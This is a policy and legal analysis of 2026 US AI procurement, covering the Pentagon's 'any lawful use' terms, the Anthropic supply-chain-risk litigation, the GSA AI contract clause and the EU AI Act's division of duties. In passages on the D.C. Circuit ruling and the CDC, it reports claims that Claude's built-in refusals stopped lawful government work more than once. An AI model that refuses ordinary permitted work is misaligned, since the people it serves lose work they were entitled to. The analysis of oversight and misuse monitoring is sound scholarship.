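The direct agreements that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 are "other transactions", which are flexible agreements for research and prototypes. They fall outside the FAR and the statute on contract disputes, so each company has whatever rights to complain or withdraw it negotiated.

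### The "any lawful use" term

The Pentagon decided in early 2026 to stop negotiating over such limits. It issued three memoranda on AI on 9 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy memorandum, which R Street's *Tech leader* quotes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services. The 180-day deadline passed on 8 July. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

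The order applies to any contract for AI services, so it should cover an integrator's contract. An integrator that accepted the term while bound by a developer's stricter policy could not always comply with both.

In talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, even where the law allowed them. A senior official cited in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* said that both categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block them. The Pentagon offered some limits, but Anthropic thought the department could still set them aside when it considered that necessary, according to a person cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The talks failed, and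 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

xAI had already agreed, on 23 February, to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful uses. No exceptions have become public, so xAI may have no contractual right to refuse a lawful request.

OpenAI's agreement followed on 27 February. The published passage permits "all lawful purposes" and defines most of its limits by reference to existing rules. For instance, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. If the department dropped that requirement, the limit might disappear too. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they existed at signing. Tillipman found only limited support for this in the published text, which dates the department's directive on autonomous weapons to 25 January 2023 but does not settle whether a later version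 would replace it. The question gained practical importance in June, when President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days.

After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on 2 March that bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. This is closer to what Anthropic wanted, since such purchases can be legal. But the clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and Tillipman thinks this leaves its interpretation to the Pentagon. She also warns that "intentionally" may exempt information about Americans that emerges as a by-product of another task. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) argue that existing intelligence powers already permit some of the surveillance OpenAI says it has ruled out.

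Besides its right to terminate, OpenAI has its own safeguards and says it will not supply models without them. The published text does not show whether the government could demand that OpenAI remove a safeguard that blocked a lawful use.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of government contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. That may mean little, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

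One of the documents described OpenAI models for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed contract and later said it was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase in a draft. The corresponding passage of the February amendment is blacked out, but the Pentagon says none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase.

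Google seems to have kept less control than OpenAI. Its April agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives it no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes wording that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Since Google has no veto, it can probably object to these uses but not refuse them. Tom's Hardware reported that Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

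Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft and Amazon also host other developers' models. If the terms cover those models, Microsoft and Amazon may have agreed to uses that the models' developers forbid.

In June, the president extended the approach to all national-security agencies. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on or prevent its use. That requirement would take away the developer's main remedy. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, including those that serve them only as subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline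 Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum is a little narrower, since it requires a pattern of conduct and lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year.

A developer that supplies only an integrator can therefore lose government business for breaking a policy it never signed, while the agency may have no obligations under the developer's policy. Another order, issued on 20 November, also applies to subcontractors. As Crowell & Moring explain, federal contractors must tell the White House about congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and must withhold communications that officials consider privileged. That could make it harder for a developer or an integrator to report a prohibited use to Congress.

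### Are contracts the right place for safety limits?

There is a reasonable case for writing safety limits into procurement contracts. Contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, as Tillipman notes in Washington Technology, so these limits don't require a new law. A contract can also give a company a legal claim it would otherwise lack. OpenAI could not normally sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, which protect Americans against unreasonable searches, but it could treat the same surveillance as a breach of its own agreement. The parties can also correct a contract quickly, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did when they added their surveillance clause within days.

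The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, so its terms can also influence the rest of the market. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems. In 2026, however, this influence has mostly worked against developers' limits. GSA, for example, has proposed a version of "any lawful use" for civilian agencies.

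Tillipman considers "regulation by contract" inadequate for questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting. Each agreement binds only its signatories, so a limit OpenAI negotiates does not bind xAI, and the Pentagon can buy from whichever company demands the fewest restrictions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. In a dispute, the government usually interprets the law first and may be the only party to do so before the use takes place.

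Tillipman is also troubled by how OpenAI's surveillance clause came about. It followed a user boycott and an open letter from technology workers, and Altman announced it on social media. The people it protects had no formal part in writing it, and they cannot enforce it because they are not parties to the contract.

Other critics object to the companies having this role at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that private corporations should not make wartime decisions that are the state's responsibility. Her criticism covers both the guardrails companies put on military models and the targeting recommendations those models produce.

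Commercial contracts do not serve the government especially well either. Tillipman argues that agencies often fail to obtain the audit rights, transparency and data protection they need when they buy AI on standard terms. She thinks the punishment of Anthropic will make this worse, because companies afraid to negotiate will not point out when the government's own proposals are inadequate. She wants Congress and the courts to settle the larger questions instead. A statute could bind every agency and supplier, regardless of who signed which contract, but someone would still have to find out when an agency broke it.

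## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon settle?

Anthropic tried at least once to find out how the military had used its model, and the attempt counted against it. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in a January 2026 raid in Venezuela, reportedly with help from Claude, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the model's use. In March, the Defense Department formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department had the right to do so.

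### The question to Palantir

Accounts of the question differ. According to Scientific American, the executive asked whether the raid had involved Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, described something closer to a challenge. In a memorandum of 2 March, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" during active operations, and that Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor" clearly permitted the use. Two weeks later he told the court that he was referring to a comment by one unnamed executive to a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin's order names neither the vendor nor the operation, but the description fits Palantir and the raid.

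Anthropic denies that it objected. On 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit uses case by case. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) treats the exchange as more serious, describing a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract prohibited the use, which left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as intended.

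Michael himself said that nobody had breached the usage policy, and he cited Anthropic's contract with Palantir to show this. The Pentagon therefore evidently thought the developer's terms mattered even when it dealt only with the integrator. The executive seems to have been investigating the only way Anthropic could. But the Pentagon was Palantir's customer, and Michael soon heard about the question.

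### From the ultimatum to the courts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the district court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

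Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions. Its terms for the Pentagon's platform suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It refused to give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and on 26 February it rejected the ultimatum. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic was to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

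A supply-chain risk, in this sense, is the danger that somebody will tamper with technology the government buys. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Challenges under the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March. The other case, in California, also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

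| | Older defence statute | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reference | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose tampering counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends the designation | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Department, 2–1 |

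After Lin's injunction in March, the administration removed its labels from Anthropic and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the D.C. Circuit left the second designation in force. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a conflict. Contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on Defense Department contracts, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk.

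On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

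### The fear of a veto

Michael's four-page memorandum supplied most of the Pentagon's reasoning. It claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. It also claimed that Anthropic's contract terms gave the company an "operational veto" by forbidding things the law allowed.

The first claim failed in the California case because Anthropic had no access to its models after delivery. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted this. Government lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern", and that Anthropic might instead secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future version. But any developer could do that, and the government conceded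 that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

The claim about a veto is harder to dismiss. A contractual ban cannot stop an operation by itself, but the officers planning the operation need to know whether the software will work and whether the supplier will call the use a breach. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product that a mission depends on. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government.

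Two of the three appeals judges raised a similar worry at the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas said, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box".

The risk that a model will behave unexpectedly is a good reason to test it thoroughly and keep a second one ready. It is a weaker reason to exclude only Anthropic, because OpenAI's and Google's models pose this risk too. Anthropic differed more clearly in that it had refused the Pentagon's contract term.

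### Why the courts disagreed

Lin ruled that the designation before her violated both the Constitution and the older statute, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She read the statute as a law against covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The Department also broke its own regulations, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered any less intrusive measure.

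On the constitutional claims, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also held that the Department should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude.

Lin thought the Department's stated reasons were a pretext, partly because its officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage. Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, then emailed Amodei two days later, on 4 March, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

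In Washington, Katsas and Rao applied the 2018 Act, which has broader wording. It covers tampering by "any person", including anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. They held that the Department had "ample support" for finding such a risk because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped government work more than once, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Department in doubt. This reasoning relies heavily on refusals that may have had little to do with the Pentagon, such as those the CDC encountered in the commercial version of Claude.

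Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words give a different picture of the threats it had in mind. Anthropic makes the related argument in its brief that Congress designed the 2018 Act to thwart deliberate sabotage by hostile actors.

The difference between the statutes cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the courts also reached opposite conclusions on the Constitution. The majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation. It also thought prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough.

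The majority's explanation fits poorly with what the government told Lin. The government's lawyers said Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the Department. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. Signing would not have removed the danger of secret tampering. And if the problem was Anthropic's refusal to sign, the Department could have chosen another supplier without calling Anthropic a security risk.

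Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, dissented over the definition of a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition. This is almost certainly a mistake for "did not", since that argument would support the majority.

### What contractors had to do

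Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have forced Palantir to stop doing any business with Anthropic, including work for private companies. It would also have applied to Amazon and Google, which supply the military, host Claude on their clouds and each own at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock. The government later conceded that no statute authorised such a boycott. Hegseth had still not withdrawn the announcement when Lin ruled in August.

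The formal designations were much narrower. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told Lin the designation in her case applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. The Justice Department said contractors could use Claude in work for civilian agencies and private customers. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

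The 2018 Act similarly lets the Department bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier for Department work. These rules affect an integrator more than most contractors, because the model is part of what it sells. Palantir had to remove Claude from the platform it supplied to the Pentagon, but it could keep offering Claude to other customers and still does.

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks. The ban also applied to every defence contractor, and officials were to write it into current and future contracts. The Pentagon could therefore pass its ban on Claude down the supply chain through its prime contractors.

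Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis" and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. Civilian agencies were affected too. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and State Department staff received an internal message to "strip them out as a sub". Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent.

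Some contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might find that easier than proving that no Pentagon project depends on Claude, but Anthropic would lose business that the designation does not restrict.

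The Department argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had never raised this problem, and that existing rules generally stop contractors from signing subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has debarred. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and a standard AI model might qualify, so the Department's argument had some merit. The Department could also have told Palantir to use a different model, though, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

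The replacement took longer than the Department had planned. The 180 days ran out at the start of September, but Palantir's technology chief did not say the change had happened until October. Palantir had a commercial interest in showing that it could change models without trouble. It could keep its customer by offering other developers' models, so it had much less to lose from the dispute than Anthropic did.

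The Department may not have broken with Anthropic completely. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

### Who may exclude a supplier, and who must monitor use

Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had never challenged that right, and Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully. The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could also treat Anthropic as a security risk. For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems, including those supplied by contractors such as Palantir. Lin's ruling stops the government from enforcing the wider boycott or carrying out Trump's ban at the agencies she found to have acted unlawfully.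 Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

Neither ruling required anyone to monitor how the military uses a model. Palantir was not a party to either case. Anthropic did not ask the judges to decide whether an integrator must include a developer's usage policy in its own contracts, keep logs for the developer or answer the developer's questions. Anthropic also did not claim that the Maduro raid had breached its terms, so the cases did not test how a developer could prove a breach it had not seen.

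However, the rulings give developers a reason to want less control. Lin sided with Anthropic partly because the company could not see or alter Claude once the Pentagon had it. The D.C. Circuit's majority treated Claude's built-in refusals and the dispute over the overseas operation as reasons to exclude the company. A developer that wants Pentagon business could respond by training its models to refuse less and by asking fewer questions. The integrator and the agency would then be left to block and detect prohibited uses, although neither court said they had to.

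## Which rules already assign duties by role?

Unlike the court rulings, GSA's standard contract clause 552.239-7001 and the European Union's AI Act already divide some duties among the companies in the chain. The AI Act, a 2024 law, sets separate duties for companies that make models, companies that build systems on them and organisations that use those systems. The GSA clause mainly protects the government's data from its suppliers. The AI Act also protects the public, but it exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes.

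### Three versions of the GSA clause

On 6 March 2026, a week after it removed Anthropic from USAi, GSA issued a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The draft placed the clause in the schedule of supplies and services, which takes precedence when parts of a federal contract conflict, so it would have overridden a developer's ban on weapons design. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft turned the government's demand to Anthropic into a standard term for every AI vendor.

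GSA revised the draft in June after strong objections from industry and announced the final version on 28 September. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", meaning that GSA changed its purchasing policy before completing a formal rulemaking. It lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contracting officers could use it before 19 October and may add it to existing contracts. GSA also planned to include it in the 6 November update of its Multiple Award Schedule.

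The final clause applies when the government buys a large language model (LLM), or a chatbot, AI agent or document tool with an LLM as a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. It does not apply to an LLM that a contractor uses only on its own internal systems. A civilian agency that buys an integrator's platform through GSA should therefore expect the clause in its contract. But the clause is part of GSA's purchasing rules, so it does not govern agreements the Pentagon signs itself, such as its agreement with OpenAI for classified systems.

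The table compares the three versions. The June column relies on *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), and the final column on FedScoop's reporting and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers affected | Any "service provider", even one without a subcontract | Four named roles | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
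| Prime contractor's duty | Answer for service providers' compliance | Exercise due diligence, and pass on the terms or obtain attestations | Use best efforts in due diligence, and document compliance |
| 72-hour notice | Security incidents | Also any known non-adherence by a supplier | Any material violation of the clause |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
| Staff access to government data | Only where strictly necessary, with a log of each access | Automated processing without human review of content | Hosting, support, security and similar firms, as far as the contract requires |
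| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

### Did the ban on refusals survive?

GSA wrote that the March ban did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) took this to mean that the ban concerned refusals made while the model is in use, not behaviour learned in training. Baker Botts similarly thought the ban was aimed at system prompts, safety filters and restrictions on particular uses.

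On that reading, a developer could have kept a model's built-in refusal to improve warheads but would have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked the same request. That distinction is hard to apply, because a system prompt can change how often a model refuses without changing its weights. Baker Botts also noted that the draft required truthful answers. Developers often make a model refuse because it can't answer reliably, so removing the refusal could have put a supplier in breach of another part of the same clause.

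Law firms disagree about whether the June text kept the ban. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reported that both the "any lawful" licence and the ban were gone, as did Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). But Letson and colleagues, of Holland & Knight, listed the ban, including its exception for model weights, among the provisions that stayed largely the same. Ramsden and Loring (2026), of Jones Walker, also found the ban in paragraph (b) of the June text.

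GSA most likely kept the ban but moved it out of the licence. In March, the ban was part of the licence that the contractor granted to the government. In June, GSA rewrote that licence to cover only the purposes and scope of work in each contract. Wiley discussed the ban as part of the old licensing terms, and a comparison of the two licences would show it missing. But Ramsden and Loring cite a specific paragraph elsewhere, which is stronger evidence than the ban's absence from the licence.

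It is less clear whether the final clause keeps the ban. The clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy, terms of service or click-through agreement, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. FedScoop's report concentrates on changes since June and mentions no change to the ban, but GSA could have either kept the ban or dropped it before then.

If the ban survived, an agency could demand that an integrator such as Palantir remove a filter based only on the developer's usage policy. If it did not, Palantir could probably keep the filter unless it conflicted with something else in the contract. Either way, the government now has an unconditional right to suspend the model, so an agency that dislikes the model's refusals can stop using it.

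### From four roles to a test based on data

The June draft divided suppliers into four roles, borrowing its categories from a risk-management framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Roughly, the LLM developer makes the model, the system operator runs it, the system integrator connects and configures it for the customer, and the service provider supplies it or related services. Each role had its own flow-down clause, so a company with several roles would have received several clauses. If an agency used Claude through Palantir, Anthropic would have been the developer, AWS probably the operator, and Palantir the integrator.

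GSA asked the public whether these roles were clear, then deleted all four definitions from the final version. The prime contractor must now pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, or operate and monitor AI. A supplier at any level of the chain counts as a "subcontractor", but only if it processes, transmits or handles government data.

Nvidia had asked for something similar. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Will reports. That rule makes sense for confidentiality, because a company that never receives the government's prompts cannot leak them, but it works less well for preventing misuse. For example, Anthropic handled no government data under Bedrock's older arrangement. It would have had duties as a developer under the June draft but may have none under the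 final clause, even though it writes the usage policy and trains the model to refuse requests.

Developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to download had a stronger case for an exemption, since they may not know who is using their work. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but called the proposal to pass contract terms down to these developers unworkable (PSC, 2026). ACT (2026), another trade association, asked GSA to exempt those that host no service. The test based on data largely exempts them, but the final clause still treats open-weight models differently from fully open ones, whose makers also publish the code and training data. The prime contractor must pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of open-weight models, but not to suppliers of fully open ones.

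### What the prime contractor must check and report

The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for every service provider's compliance. Jenner & Block pointed out that a provider might have no government contract and might not know it was supporting federal work. The June draft was more practical for contractors. A supplier that would not sign the flow-down clause could instead provide an attestation, a statement from someone with authority at the supplier that it had met the requirements.

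The final clause keeps attestations and adds documented due diligence. But an integrator may have little power over a large developer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that integrators cannot stop a model provider's staff from reviewing content or guarantee that the provider's model is neutral. Palantir could ask Anthropic for an attestation and keep the answer on file, but it could not inspect Claude's weights for political bias.

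BSA, a software industry association, wanted GSA to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility. The final version does so to a small extent. When compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed, the contractor must provide guidance, documentation and the technical means to comply. An agency that has received this help has less excuse for configuring the model carelessly.

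The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. This rule covers suppliers' conduct, and the customer is the only recipient it names. For example, the integrator would have to report an AWS employee who copied an agency's prompts without permission. But the clause would not require anyone to report an agency engineer who used Claude to improve a warhead, in breach of Anthropic's usage policy.

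The duty to report weaker guardrails has a similar limit. If Anthropic trained a new version of Claude that refused fewer questions about dangerous pathogens, the integrator would have seven days from identifying the change to tell the government. But if Anthropic handles no government data, the clause may not require it to warn the integrator, which would have to find out through testing or its own contract with Anthropic. The agency might also welcome the change, as the CDC presumably would have when Claude was refusing its prompts. In March, GSA worded the duty to cover weaker guardrails "impacting lawful usage", which suggests it was more concerned with the quality of the government's work than with the risk that unlawful work would become easier.

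### Eyes-off handling and the missing text

The "eyes-off" handling requirement, which limits supplier staff's access to government data, is the clause's biggest obstacle to monitoring for misuse. In March, GSA proposed letting staff read the data when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, if the supplier logged and justified each access. The June draft set stricter technical controls. It required systems to process prompts and generate answers without human review, encryption to make the data unreadable to staff, and audit logs to record activity without capturing the data.

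Under the June controls, a supplier's log for the warhead request might show that an account sent Claude a message at 10.40 and received an answer two seconds later, but it could not show that the message was about a warhead. An automated classifier could still check the text as it passed through the system. If the classifier flagged the request, though, nobody at the supplier could read it to see whether the flag was right.

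The flag might itself count as government data. The March definition included logs and metadata, and exempted only technical data, such as processing times, that revealed nothing about the government's use. The final clause exempts more technical information but also defines "government usage context". The term covers records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A log showing that a weapons laboratory had triggered a warhead classifier 40 times in a week would probably meet that definition.

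Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist, had proposed a similar test at a GSA listening session in July. She said the new definition helped clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and damaging a product's performance, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. For a developer looking for misuse, however, the main effect of the new definition is to make it clearer that the evidence belongs to the government.

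Both drafts also barred suppliers from using government data to train or improve a model for other customers, or to inform their own strategy or operations. The March draft extended the training ban to other machine-learning models, so Anthropic could not have used a warhead prompt that got past its classifier to train a better classifier. And if Anthropic withdrew Claude because of what it learned from an agency's prompts, the agency could argue that Anthropic had used government data to make a business decision.

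Anthropic's original 30-day retention rule would have been hard to reconcile with these limits. Its newer arrangement, in which customers hold the data and review is automated, fits them better. But the government would still decide whether a person could investigate a warning.

The final clause gives suppliers slightly more access. Cloud hosts and firms that provide technical support, security or maintenance may receive government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. An agency that wanted a supplier to look for misuse could include that task in the contract. Without such a term, the supplier would struggle to show that enforcing its own usage policy was necessary to perform the work.

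Keeping supplier staff away from the text makes sense because an agency's prompts may contain tax records, medical files or the names of people under investigation, which staff could leak if they read them. The agency loses nothing under the rule. Both drafts required the system to provide a record of its intermediate steps, including how it retrieved data, so that the government could trace an answer to its sources. An honest inspector general could learn a great deal from that record if the agency's leadership allowed access to it.

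### What suppliers and critics wanted

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and the public argument was mostly about costs, open-source models and political neutrality. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported major objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others. Industry concerns included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles", which required suppliers to keep their models truthful and free of ideological bias. Palantir went furthest, asking GSA to withdraw the rule. After GSA published the final text, Microsoft declined to comment on it, and Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to FedScoop.

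The neutrality rule mattered to integrators because the June draft applied it to system prompts and retrieved documents as well as the model's training. Palantir or its customers choose the prompts and documents, so a developer's neutral model would not have been enough. The final clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, but the government may still test it for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that this phrase could mean very different things to different people.

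Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but warned that an official could still "attempt to force the hand of a vendor". This worry is reasonable, particularly for refusals. If a model declined to sort citizens by their political views, an official might call the refusal ideological, and the agency could suspend the model without having to prove the claim.

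### Duties the clause gives to nobody

No version of the clause requires anyone to stop a government user from breaking the law, the agency's own rules or a developer's usage policy. The March draft came closest. It would have required contractors to get better at detecting systems that generate "illegal or prohibited content", but it excluded the government's own outputs from the evaluation. A contractor could have tested the model on sample questions without checking how the agency was using it.

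The clause also does not require anyone to investigate such a use. Both drafts required suppliers to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, such as a break-in, but an authorised analyst's misuse of a working system is not a security incident. The clause sets no penalty for the agency. The contractor can owe the government the cost of removing a failed system, up to 25 per cent of the affected order under the final version, but the clause provides no compensation for anyone the system harmed.

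If an agency used a model to compile a list of its online critics, its suppliers would all comply with the clause as long as they encrypted the posts, kept their staff from reading them and deleted them on time. The people on the list would have no claim under the clause.

### The EU AI Act's division of roles

The AI Act comes closer to dividing responsibility for misuse, because it covers harm to people outside the contract. Suppose a European police force buys a platform that uses Claude to assess the reliability of evidence. Anthropic would be the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", and the integrator selling the platform under its own name would be the provider of the AI system. The police force would be the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The Act has no separate role for cloud hosts, whose duties may depend on what they supply.

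Article 53 requires the model provider to document its model and give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The documentation must include the provider's acceptable-use policy. An integrator in Europe is therefore entitled to know the provider's rules, although Article 53 does not require the integrator to include them in its customer contracts.

Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which may pose "systemic" risks across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model, protect it against theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from the model's use. These duties would clearly cover large-scale help with biological weapons but probably not a single police force's improper search, so Article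 55 gives Anthropic no general duty to watch each customer.

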